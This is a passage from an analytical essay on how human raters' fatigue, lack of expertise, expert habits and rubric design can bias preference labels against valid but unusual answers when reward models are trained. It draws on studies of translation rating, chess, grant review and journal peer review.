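
If raters' states vary around a stable preference, the effects on their labels cancel out like other random errors. But if many raters spend much of their time in a state that pushes their labels the same way, the labels are biased.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose rested raters find the two repairs equally good and choose the patch 50% of the time, while tired raters choose it 73% of the time, as if it were better by one unit of reward. If tired raters supply 60% of the labels, the patch wins 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 73%, or about 64% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward model trained on these labels would score the patch almost 0.6 units higher than the other repair.

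A developer who identifies unreliable raters by checking who disagrees with the rest would miss raters who are all tired in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no measurements. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and that there is less about people who compare answers.

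The effect of short time limits on raters' judgements is hard to test, partly because preference datasets usually leave out how long raters had been working, when they took breaks and how heavy their workload was. Timestamps are often available, but a long gap between two labels could mean a careful check, a difficult pair or a break.

### Whether hurry favours the familiar answer

Research on the recognition heuristic comes closest to showing that people in a hurry specifically favour what is familiar. In *On the Psychology of the Recognition Heuristic*, Pachur and Hertwig (2006) asked people which of two infectious diseases was more common. They argued that people know whether they recognize a name before they can recall anything else about it, so recognition should have the most influence when time is short. As they predicted, people under time pressure more often chose the disease they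 recognized. Choosing the unrecognized disease took longer, and people could do it when they knew something specific about the recognized one, such as that it had almost died out.

A hurried rater may likewise choose the patch before she has worked out what is good about the restructuring. But the participants in these experiments chose between two names within seconds and from memory alone. A rater with three minutes can read both answers, and the unfamiliar one may include an explanation of its approach.

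No published experiment appears to have varied both how long raters have and how conventional the answers are. Such an experiment could show raters pairs of equally good answers, one conventional and one unusual, and randomly assign them a short or long time limit. If time pressure increases the bias toward conventional answers, raters with less time should choose the conventional answer more often.

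The experiment would take a manageable amount of rating time. Suppose raters with plenty of time choose the conventional answer in 50% of pairs and hurried raters choose it in 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 390 independent judgements in each group, and more if each rater judged many pairs. With limits of 5 and 30 minutes, 390 judgements per group would take at most 230 hours, compared with the 150 hours of human work in the study by Wen and colleagues.

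If both groups chose the conventional answer 60% of the time, giving raters half an hour instead of five minutes would not reduce the bias. The cause would more likely be something that extra time doesn't change, such as how much the raters know about the subject.

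## What non-experts miss in valid unusual work

A rater with plenty of time can still fail to see that the restructuring works. She has to recognize that it does the same job as the patch, even though the two pieces of code look nothing alike. Research on physics learning suggests that beginners often miss this kind of similarity.

### Sorting problems by looks or by principle

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The problems came from a textbook, three from each of eight chapters. Participants had no pencil or paper, so they could not solve the problems first.

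Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the PhD students and 8.6 for the undergraduates), and both sorted the cards in almost the same way when they repeated the task, but the two groups' piles were different. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students paired problems that looked different but involved the same law, such as the conservation of energy. Of the 20 kinds of pile that more than one person in a group made, only five appeared in both groups.

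The PhD students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that the PhD students had to think further into each problem to find the principle. An expert rater may need that extra time too, which is another reason a very short limit could reduce her advantage.

For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 20 problems that varied the objects and the laws separately, so two problems could have almost the same wording but need different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them entirely by surface features, and filed two momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy. A fourth-year undergraduate used the laws but split them up by object. A graduate student sorted by law but differed from the researchers on four classifications, and a professor differed on one. The experiment tested one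 person at each level, and the professor had already spent considerable time on the same problems for another task.

Novices and experts seem to notice mostly the same words in a physics problem, but they infer different things from them. When eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, their choices overlapped heavily, and the graduate students mostly circled fewer of the same words. When explaining how they would approach each problem, two physicists cited things like a "before and after situation", which they had to work out from the text, while two novices cited words already in it, such as "friction" and "gravity". If the same holds for code, pointing a crowd rater to the right lines of the restructuring would not be enough.

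The two groups may be less distinct than these small samples suggest. For *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave three whole classes a similar task that included some of the original problems, and they report findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues.

A rater who relies on surface features can easily match the patch to the user's complaint, because both are about a missing address. The restructuring looks to her like a redesign that nobody requested. She can't point to a fault in it, but she has nothing familiar to compare it with. This is an inference, because the physics students sorted problems and did not judge solutions.

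### A translation that linguists reworded on purpose

Translation offers a closer test because a sentence usually has many correct translations. Some follow the original word by word, while others restructure the sentence. Researchers have asked people with different training to rate the same translations.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared ten German translations of the same English news articles, taken from the 2020 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Seven came from machine translation systems and three from humans. The systems are long superseded, but how people rated their translations still matters. For one of the human translations, linguists reworded an existing translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The result is close to a valid unusual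 solution because it conveys the article's meaning in a form few readers would expect.

The ten translations received four sets of ratings. For the official competition, a mix of researchers and translators scored each passage from 0 to 100 against the English original. The organizers removed raters who failed quality checks and adjusted the scores for how harsh or lenient each remaining rater was. Freitag and colleagues then hired crowd raters, who used a seven-point scale from 0 to 6. A 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, and a 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes. The scale included no instruction to prefer literal wording. Six professional translators used the same scale.

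Instead of giving an overall score, six other professionals highlighted individual errors, up to five per passage, and labelled each by type and severity. A minor error counted 1 point and a major one 5, but a minor punctuation error counted 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse counted 25. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Raters | Ratings per passage | Reworded translation | Best machine translation | Place of the reworded translation |
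|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official competition, adjusted score | 100 researchers and translators | 0.47 | 0.299 | 0.495 | 10th |
| Seven-point scale | 276 crowd raters | 1 | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5th |
| Seven-point scale | 6 professionals | 3 | 4.32 | 3.95 | 3rd |
| Error points (lower is better) | 6 other professionals | 3 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 3rd |

Both groups of professionals ranked the reworded translation above every machine translation and below the two ordinary human ones. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are biased towards literal translations, which are easy to rate, while professionals can see that the reworded version is correct.

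Literal translations may be easier to rate because a rater can check them against the original word by word. With a free translation, she has to decide whether two differently built sentences mean the same thing. The physics students' piles suggest that people with less training have trouble with this kind of judgment.

### Whether the crowd really penalized the rewording

The reworded version got its worst result, tenth place, from the official English-to-German raters, who were researchers and translators. It isn't clear how many of them translated for a living. Crowd raters placed it fifth, ahead of five of the seven machines.

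The reworded version was also close to placing higher than tenth. Its adjusted score was 0.299, and the translations in seventh, eighth and ninth place scored between 0.312 and 0.326. Before the adjustment it was ninth, with 84.2 points out of 100, and three machine translations were within half a point of it. On average, the official ratings covered fewer than half the passages, and the documents rated were not the same for every translation, so a harder set could have lowered its rank by a few places. Harder documents would explain less of the gap to the best machine translation, which scored 88.6 before the adjustment.

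The crowd's ten averages ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, whereas the professionals' averages on the same scale ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd may have found it hard to tell the translations apart, in which case their averages would bunch together and chance would determine much of the ranking.

However, poor discrimination and a preference for literal wording should affect the scores differently. Raters who discriminate poorly would score all ten translations closer together, with no extra penalty for the reworded one. A straight line fitted to the professionals' and the crowd's published average scores gives a rough test. It predicts a crowd score of 5.12 for the reworded version, which actually got 5.04. That shortfall of 0.08 points is the largest of the ten, but the weakest machine translation fell short by 0.07. The crowd may have penalized rewording, but with only one reworded translation,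 so small a gap can't be distinguished from chance.

The reworded translation also deserved part of its lower rating. The professionals who marked errors gave it 1.41 error points, compared with 0.75 and 0.91 for the two ordinary human translations, so pushing the rewording as far as possible probably introduced some mistakes. The crowd was therefore right to rank it below both of them, and only its rank relative to the machine translations is in dispute.

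The study's Chinese-to-English results weaken the case that crowd raters specifically dislike free wording. The crowd ranked two ordinary human translations second and seventh out of ten, while professionals ranked them first and second. Neither translation was meant to be unusual, so crowd raters can evidently underrate good human work for other reasons.

The error counts make it less likely that professional translators scored the reworded version above the best machine translation only because they had learned to admire free translation. Most of the gap came from accuracy errors, for which the reworded version lost 0.91 points and the machine translation lost 1.40. A taste for elegant German would not easily lead someone to mark extra mistranslations in a machine's output. Translators may still reward free translation too much, and experts in general have blind spots.

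### Translators and other readers

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, compared translators with non-translators who had an advanced command of the source language. Both groups ranked competing translations side by side, with ties allowed. The machine translations came from the 2019 WMT competition.

The German-to-English comparison used one machine translation and two human ones. One of the human translations was unusual in that it shared noticeably fewer word sequences with the other two texts. Both translators who judged the texts preferred it to the other human translation, one by 49% to 35% of the sentences and the other by 56% to 37%. The non-translator preferred the less unusual human version by 40% to 30%. The non-translator also preferred the machine translation to the unusual version, by 66% to 19%, whereas both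 translators again favoured the unusual version.

This looks like a preference for the conventional. Someone who couldn't tell the translations apart would have split the choices about evenly, but this reader consistently made the opposite choice from the translators. However, this was only one reader, who also preferred the machine translation to the more ordinary human one by 59% to 22%, so a liking for the machine's style could explain much of the pattern.

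The other two language directions do not show the same pattern. For English to German, three non-translators slightly preferred the machine translation and two translators, taken together, slightly preferred the human one, but neither difference was statistically significant. One of the two translators favoured the machine translation. For English to Russian, both groups clearly preferred the human translation, the non-translators by a slightly larger margin.

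In an experiment on Chinese news, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had two professional translators and three non-experts rank one human and two machine translations of 299 sentences. The non-experts were language technology researchers who spoke Chinese natively. Both groups ranked the three translations in the same order, with the human one first. The non-experts differed mainly in distinguishing less clearly between the translations.

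The professionals placed the human translation further above the better machine translation than the non-experts did. On a scale calculated from the rankings, the gap was 1.05 points for the professionals and only 0.38 for the non-experts, which was not a significant difference between the two translations. Both groups easily saw that the other machine translation was much worse. The non-experts also agreed with one another less, scoring 0.13 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.25 for the professionals. Läubli and colleagues take this to mean that non-experts overlook nuances and so judge machine translation more leniently. Such leniency would shrink an excellent answer's lead whether or not the answer was conventional.

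If raters like literal wording because they can check it against the original, readers who never see the original should lack that reason to like it. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature*, Thai, Karpinska and colleagues (2022) gave 150 paragraphs from French, German and Russian novels to three literary translators, one for each language. Each paragraph had a published human translation and a Google Translate version. Three other people, with experience in creative writing, copy-editing or English literature, judged the same pairs without seeing the original text.

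The translators preferred the human version 84% of the time and the other readers 85%. Nearly half of the errors the translators found in the machine versions were overly literal passages, so these readers were largely rejecting literal prose. This fits the idea that literal translation makes checking easier but doesn't in itself please readers. However, people who write and edit for a living are experts in English prose, so they can't stand in for crowd raters.

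Two of the disagreements show that readers without the original judged by ease of reading. In one, all three chose the machine's plainer paragraph and praised its "commonplace vocabulary", among other things. The translator chose the human version because the machine had written "bard" where the Russian meant "lord". In the other, all three chose the freer human version because it read well, while the translator rejected it for changing the meaning.

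### Poems and stories

Poetry gives clearer evidence of a preference. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked non-experts to judge poems by well-known poets and ChatGPT's imitations of those poets. The participants rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and did slightly worse than chance at identifying which poems a human had written. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

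If that is right, these readers failed to notice quality and also counted difficulty against the poem, as a hurried rater might count a program's unfamiliar structure against it. But no experts rated the same poems under the same conditions, so these readers can't be compared with trained ones. There is also no test for whether a poem works, and a reader who prefers a clear poem to an obscure one isn't necessarily wrong.

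*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares how experts and general readers judged short passages in the style of award-winning authors. Writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote some of the passages, and AI models wrote the others. When the models had only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human passages, but general readers did not. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages too. The researchers link this change partly to a drop in clichés.

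The experts minded clichés, which are highly conventional wording, more than the general readers did. The general readers' tolerance suggests weaker discrimination on this point, but it does not show that they marked down original phrases. Training a model on their labels would still do less to discourage stock phrases. The experts' change of mind also makes it unlikely that they were simply hostile to machine writing, because the readers did not know who had written what.

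A third example involves choices rather than ratings. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of Artbreeder, a website where people make new images by altering one another's. Across 130,882 chains of images, users tended to pick simpler and less novel images to work on, even though more novel ones led to more popular results. These choices favored the conventional, but they may not reflect users' judgments of quality, because the software made some images easier to reach than others and users may not have been choosing the images they thought were best.

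Individually, the comparisons with experts mostly show that non-experts distinguish good work from bad less sharply, with a few signs that they also prefer familiar work. Collecting more labels can partly make up for difficulty telling good work from bad, but not for a consistent preference. That difficulty can also lead to a consistent preference if raters who see no difference in quality choose what they recognize.

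### Raters who could no longer skip

A developer can limit the damage by letting raters skip subjects they don't know. Google's guidelines for contractors working on Gemini once told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Google reversed this in December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. The new wording was: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

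According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could no longer skip a task unless a large part of the material was missing, such as the whole answer, or it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by sending the task to someone who knew more.

Google defended the change by saying that people rate more than facts. A rater with no medical training can still notice that an answer about heart disease is badly laid out. A spokesperson told Engadget that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters rate only what they understand. The company also repeated that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

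That defence is reasonable if Google keeps the parts of a rating separate. Suppose a rater who can't program sees the two repairs and understands the explanations and layout but not the code. Her scores for explanation and layout do no harm in a column for presentation. But if they go into an overall score, the repair with the better explanation wins, and a small, familiar change is usually easier to explain to a layperson. The note about her lack of knowledge helps only if someone uses it to discard or discount her verdict on the code. Google has not made public how it uses these notes.

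Raters still faced unfamiliar subjects the following year. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian investigation, for which the newspaper interviewed ten current and former workers at the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently been told to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge". SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* describes a later Guardian article in which AI raters made similar complaints about medical answers. These accounts come from a few workers, so they can't show how often this happens.

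Many of these people were highly educated. GlobalLogic divided its raters into generalists, whose pay started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who started at $21 and included small groups with specialized knowledge. Most of its first hires were teachers, and others were writers or had doctorates in physics. But an expert rater is an expert only for some prompts. A physicist judging an answer about bladder cancer is in the same position as a crowd rater, although she may be more confident.

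The specialists may also have become harder to reach. Workers told the Guardian that the number of super raters had grown from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000, and that layoffs during 2025 then cut the whole workforce, including generalists, to about 1,500. According to an AFP report reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*, almost 250 people were dismissed in September 2025. It is unknown how many of them had specialized knowledge, or whether the rule against skipping still applies.

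A rater's knowledge can also be lost after the rating. When two GlobalLogic raters gave different ratings, they had to meet and agree on one. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli told the newspaper that group discussion can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the result. A programmer who had traced the restructuring and found that it worked would have to defend it to a colleague who recognized only the patch. If she gave way, the final ratings would agree, and people using them later would not know that one rater had understood the code.

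## When experts also reject the unfamiliar

Professional translators recognized the heavily reworded translation as good work, but experts may not always be open to unusual answers. Although an expert programmer knows more ways to check the restructuring than a crowd rater, she has also written far more patches. Psychologists have tested whether this kind of experience hinders people, mostly by watching them solve problems rather than judge solutions.

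### A known method that hides a better one

The Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set, occurs when a familiar method comes to mind first and keeps people from finding a better one. Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the task is to measure out 100 units using jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

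Luchins's participants solved five water-jug puzzles with one method. The next two puzzles could be solved with that method or a shorter one. For example, to measure 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units, you can take 23 and two 3s from 49, or just take 3 from 23. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of participants missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the first five puzzles.

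A few minutes of practice with jugs doesn't make anyone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested strong chess players, whose ratings measure their skill precisely. In the first experiment, players thought aloud, with no time limit, as they looked for the shortest win in a position. The position contained both the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that good players learn early, and a less familiar win in three moves. Players who missed the shorter win then saw nearly the same position, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them now found the three-move win, so they hadn't missed it earlier for lack of knowledge.

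In a second experiment, players had five minutes to find the best move in more ordinary positions. The researchers also showed twelve other experts the solutions and asked them to predict how many players at each level would find the better one.

| Players | Found the shorter mate | Predicted | Found the best move in four other positions | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | no figure | 92% (with international masters) | 97% |
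| International masters | 50% | 86% | 92% (with grandmasters) | 97% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% | 69% | 89% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% | 35% | 73% |

The groups were small (the 18% represents two masters), but the effect weakened with skill in both experiments. The effect was also large. Candidate masters rank about three standard deviations above the average rated player, who has almost no chance of beating one in a normal game. Yet when the smothered mate was available, candidate masters did no better than average players did without it.

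Extra time might not have helped. In the first experiment, players stopped looking for something better than the smothered mate after a median of 7 to 10 seconds, whether or not they had found it. More thought improves chess moves on average, but a longer time limit doesn't help someone who stops looking once they have a good answer. Similarly, an expert rater who sees that the patch works may submit her label with most of her time left.

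### What experts look at, and what they reject

In a follow-up study, the researchers tracked the eyes of candidate masters as they worked on one of the two versions of the smothered-mate position. None of the players given the version with the familiar solution found the shorter win, while all of those given the other version did. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that even though players said they were searching for alternatives, their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the smothered mate. The familiar idea also had a lasting effect. Experts who had already seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to solve the version with only the shorter win, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not seen the position before.

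An expert reading the restructuring may likewise keep looking near the dispatch step, where she would have put the patch. But she doesn't have to invent the restructuring, because the model has written it. The twelve experts who made the predictions saw both solutions, and they found the better one so obvious that they badly overestimated how many players would spot it. This suggests the effect is much weaker when someone else supplies the answer. However, those experts also knew the answer was right, while a rater has to work that out herself.

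A third chess experiment more closely resembles rating. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three similar positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, one piece stood on a different square, and the plan failed. In the third, the piece was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Only four players, all grandmasters, solved the third position. Most players mentioned the right plan but rejected it because the detail that had ruined it before still influenced them. Similarly, a programmer who remembers a restructuring that broke another shop's program could reject this restructuring for a fault it doesn't have.

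### Research proposals assigned at random

Grant reviewing is even closer to rating, because reviewers judge other people's work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a competition for research ideas about endocrine disease at an American medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers, some of whom had never worked on the disease, scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

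The researchers measured how close an evaluator's work was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. They counted a proposal as more novel if a larger share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science research.

Evaluators closest to a proposal's subject scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones. Evaluators were assigned at random, so closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think closer experts see more of a proposal's faults. This harshness does little damage when one rater compares two answers, since an expert who takes a point off both repairs still prefers the same one. It could matter when different people score the answers separately. If the developer sends the restructuring to a specialist and the patch to a generalist, the restructuring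 could lose a point just because a specialist scored it.

In a straight-line fit to 689 of the scores, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. These evaluators seem to have liked some novelty but disliked a lot of it.

The novelty result is less secure than the closeness result because nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same. The researchers adjusted for factors including each proposal's topic and length and its author's publication record. But they had no measure of how good the proposals really were, and they accept that very novel ideas may have worse prospects on average.

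The study did not detect a smaller penalty for novelty among evaluators who knew the subject better. If ignorance of the field caused the penalty, the closest experts should have applied it least. Perhaps the most novel proposals lay outside everyone's experience, or the sample was too small to show a modest difference. The evaluators were all medical researchers, so the study doesn't show whether laypeople would have been harsher or kinder. Scores for novel proposals also varied no more than scores for other proposals, so averaging more scores would not have removed the penalty.

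Experts may favour the methods they were trained in, as well as familiar ideas. *Addressing animal methods bias through government-led initiatives* cites a study of neuroscience grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which 72% of the funded projects used animals. Among the reviewers, 43% had expertise in animal methods, the most common kind, and panels with more of this expertise were more likely to fund animal research. This is only a correlation, and animal studies may have been the right choice for many of the questions. But at a 2024 workshop on the subject, researchers said reviewers had insisted on animal experiments to validate their work.

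### Why journals seem kinder to novelty

Studies of journals have had different results. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list included pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together, and as conventional if most of its pairs were common. A manuscript with a few rare pairs among mostly common ones could be both.

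The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. Manuscripts that were both novel and conventional generally did best. Expert raters might therefore rate a code restructuring higher if the answer explains it in terms they already use, though nobody in this study was judging code.

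Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors making the final decision accepted the most novel fifth of papers 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel, even when outside reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about both. The reviewers showed little preference either way, except at the physics journals, where they slightly favoured novelty. This suggests that experts can be neutral about novelty. Reviewers are a better comparison for raters than editors are, because they judge the work but don't decide what happens to it.

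Missing data could make the journals look fairer than they are. The researchers measured novelty mainly from published versions, so they left out rejected manuscripts they could not trace to another journal, including about half of those that *Cell* rejected. If journals turned down novel papers that were never published elsewhere, the study would not count them. The researchers had the original manuscripts for some *Cell* submissions, and a check of these also found a preference for novelty.

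The main difference from the grant study is that journal reviewers see finished results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which a surprising idea has to contradict what reviewers already believe. Grant applicants can offer only arguments for such an idea, whereas a paper can include results showing that it worked. The model fits both findings, but the two studies also measured novelty differently, so seeing results may not fully explain the difference. If the model is right, an expert who can run the restructured program should be more open to it than one who only reads a description.

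Even published novel work seems to struggle at first. *Bias against Novelty in Science*, by Wang, Veugelers and colleagues, found that novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower citation rates than expected and take longer to gain recognition. Researchers in other fields cite novel papers more than ordinary ones, but researchers in the papers' own field do not. Citations don't directly measure quality, and researchers in another field may cite a paper because its method is new to them. Still, the people who knew the subject best did not take up novel work most readily.

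### How far experts agree about what is new

Experts often disagree even about ordinary work. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and 2021. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports that different reviewers would change the decision on roughly 17% to 35% of proposals for medical and other research grants.

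In a 2025 study by Si and others, researchers also varied considerably in how novel they found AI-generated research ideas. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and reports a new one, in which specialists used a shared rubric to score 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. The specialists had at least five years' experience in the relevant field.

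These specialists agreed to some extent on whether an idea was new, but not on whether it would work. On a scale where 0 again means chance agreement, their agreement on innovativeness was 0.33 in language technology and 0.46 in materials chemistry. Their agreement on technical validity, or whether an idea is feasible, was −0.03 and −0.28. The comparison is imperfect because they scored innovativeness only for ideas they had already judged specific and feasible enough, and only four experts covered materials chemistry.

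Hirota and colleagues found more agreement when they compared which ideas each expert placed in the top half. They divided the number of ideas that both experts had picked by the number that at least one had picked. However, two people who each chose half the ideas at random would score about one third on this measure, so chance overlap accounts for part of the higher figures.

The study's AI judges provide better evidence that the scores were not just noise. An AI judge that had seen some of an expert's earlier scores usually matched her new scores better than one that had seen other people's. If each expert applies her own stable standard, an unusual answer's score depends partly on which expert rates it.

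Experts' judgments of novelty may also partly reflect fashion. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers gave higher marks for empirical novelty to papers that cited more recent work, while their marks for technical novelty hardly differed. An unusual solution built on an old, neglected technique could therefore get less credit for being new.

AI judges may be even more conventional than human experts. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) compared the papers that human reviewers placed in the top tier with those chosen by a ranking system built on a GPT model. The human reviewers' choices differed more in topic from other papers at the same conference. But a paper on a rare topic can still use a standard method.

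### Missing that an answer is valid, and marking it down anyway

Experts can undervalue an unusual answer because they don't see that it is valid, or they can recognize that it is valid and still give it too little credit. For example, if a student solves an algebra problem with a geometric argument, a teacher who can't follow the geometry may mark it wrong. Another teacher may see that the argument is correct but take off marks because the class learned a different method. That deduction is fair if the exam was meant to test the method taught in class, but if the exam only required a correct solution, the teacher is penalizing the student for taking an unusual approach.

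Teaching the first teacher geometry should help, but the second already knows enough. This difference could matter a lot to a developer who hires experts. In an invented example, suppose a crowd rater recognizes 40 of 100 valid restructurings as valid, an expert recognizes 90, and each unfairly marks down a fifth of those she recognizes. The crowd rater then treats 32 fairly and the expert 72. Training the expert to recognize all 100 would raise her total only to 80. Whether she treats the other 20 fairly depends on what she values or what her instructions tell her to reward.

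In the chess results, the players' errors were all failures to see that a plan was valid. Even the specialists who named the right plan rejected it because they thought it would fail, and better players made this mistake less often. The grant scores are harder to interpret. Boudreau and colleagues believe that evaluators misunderstood the most novel proposals, but concede that some evaluators may have understood them and disliked the uncertainty. The reviewers who asked for animal experiments may have doubted the other methods, or may have accepted those methods and still wanted the usual kind of proof.

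A rating form could separate the two problems by asking whether each answer works before asking which is better. An expert who says that the restructuring fails has not recognized that it is valid. If she says that both repairs work but scores the patch 6 and the restructuring 4, she must be reacting to something else. The form should also ask for her reason, because the patch might have a real advantage, such as easier maintenance. A single preference label records none of this, so a developer who sees only the label could easily pay for training that the rater does not need.

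### When an expert's verdict deserves more trust

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed manuscripts that three elite medical journals had accepted or rejected. They found that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions, judged by how popular the papers later became. But the editors and reviewers could still have judged rare, unusual papers poorly, because such papers are too few to affect the average much.

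An expert's advantage over a crowd rater should be greatest when she knows how to test the answer. She can create an order without an address, follow it through the restructured program, and think of old orders that might still cause a crash. If she has only a description, she must rely on what usually works, as the grant evaluators did. But if trusted tests already show that both repairs work, a crowd rater can read the results too, and the expert loses much of her advantage.

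Her experience also has to cover the method in the answer, not just the subject. A programmer who has patched shop software for ten years knows the subject well, but someone who has redesigned such programs can better judge the restructuring. The chess results suggest that hiring raters with moderate expertise may be a problem. Candidate masters knew the familiar solution well enough to be distracted by it, and only the very best players reliably got past it.

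Experts' habits tend to count against unusual answers, so an expert who approves the restructuring after testing it probably has good reasons. Her approval is weaker evidence if developers have trained the model to satisfy people like her, as the programs that fooled computer-science students showed. A rejection is most useful when it names a fault that someone else can check. Another programmer can run the program and confirm in a minute that "it crashes on orders saved before the change," but "it changes too much" may mean only that the expert would have written the patch instead.

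## How rubrics and reference answers penalize approaches their authors did not foresee

An expert may run the restructuring, see that it works, and still have to give it a low score because the rubric awards points for something else. A natural way to write a rubric before seeing any answers is to take one good solution and break it into parts that a rater can look for. The rater then decides whether the answer meets each criterion and adds up the points:

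score = points for the criteria the answer meets ÷ points available

Some rubrics also subtract points for listed faults. Nothing unlisted affects the score, so an unforeseen approach can lose points for omitting a listed step and gain none for unlisted merits.

### Points for steps and points for results

Suppose an author with the standard patch in mind writes a 10-point rubric for repairing the shop's program. The table lists the scores this rubric gives to the two working repairs and to a faulty patch, which fails a test because it checks for a missing address but not for a blank one. It also lists the scores all three get from a rubric based on results.

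| Rubric | Criterion and points | Standard patch | Restructuring | Faulty patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Finds the faulty function (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steps | Adds an input check (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Steps | Tests that check (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Steps | Passes all tests (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Steps | Explains the change (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps | **Total** | **10** | **6** | **7** |
| Results | Passes all tests (6) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
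| Results | Introduces no new fault (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Results | Explains the change (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Results | **Total** | **10** | **10** | **4** |

Under the first rubric, the restructuring loses four points because it has no check before the dispatch step and therefore no test of one. As a result, it scores below the faulty patch. A rater who applies the rubric as written would give this score even if she had more time, knew the subject well and had no preference for patches.

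A rater's expertise could help if she is free to interpret the criteria. An expert might decide that asking for the address when an order is created counts as an input check, and give the restructuring all 10 points. A crowd rater looking for a new line just before dispatch would probably not count it as one.

The second rubric gives both working repairs full marks, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can look for a particular line of code, but a rater needs time and skill to establish that a change introduces no new fault. People presumably write criteria about steps partly because they are easier to apply. Sometimes the step is also a real requirement. If the shop's rules require a check just before dispatch, the restructuring breaks them and should lose points.

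The restructuring cannot earn credit under either rubric for preventing the same fault elsewhere in the program, because no criterion covers this and both repairs already have the maximum score under the second rubric.

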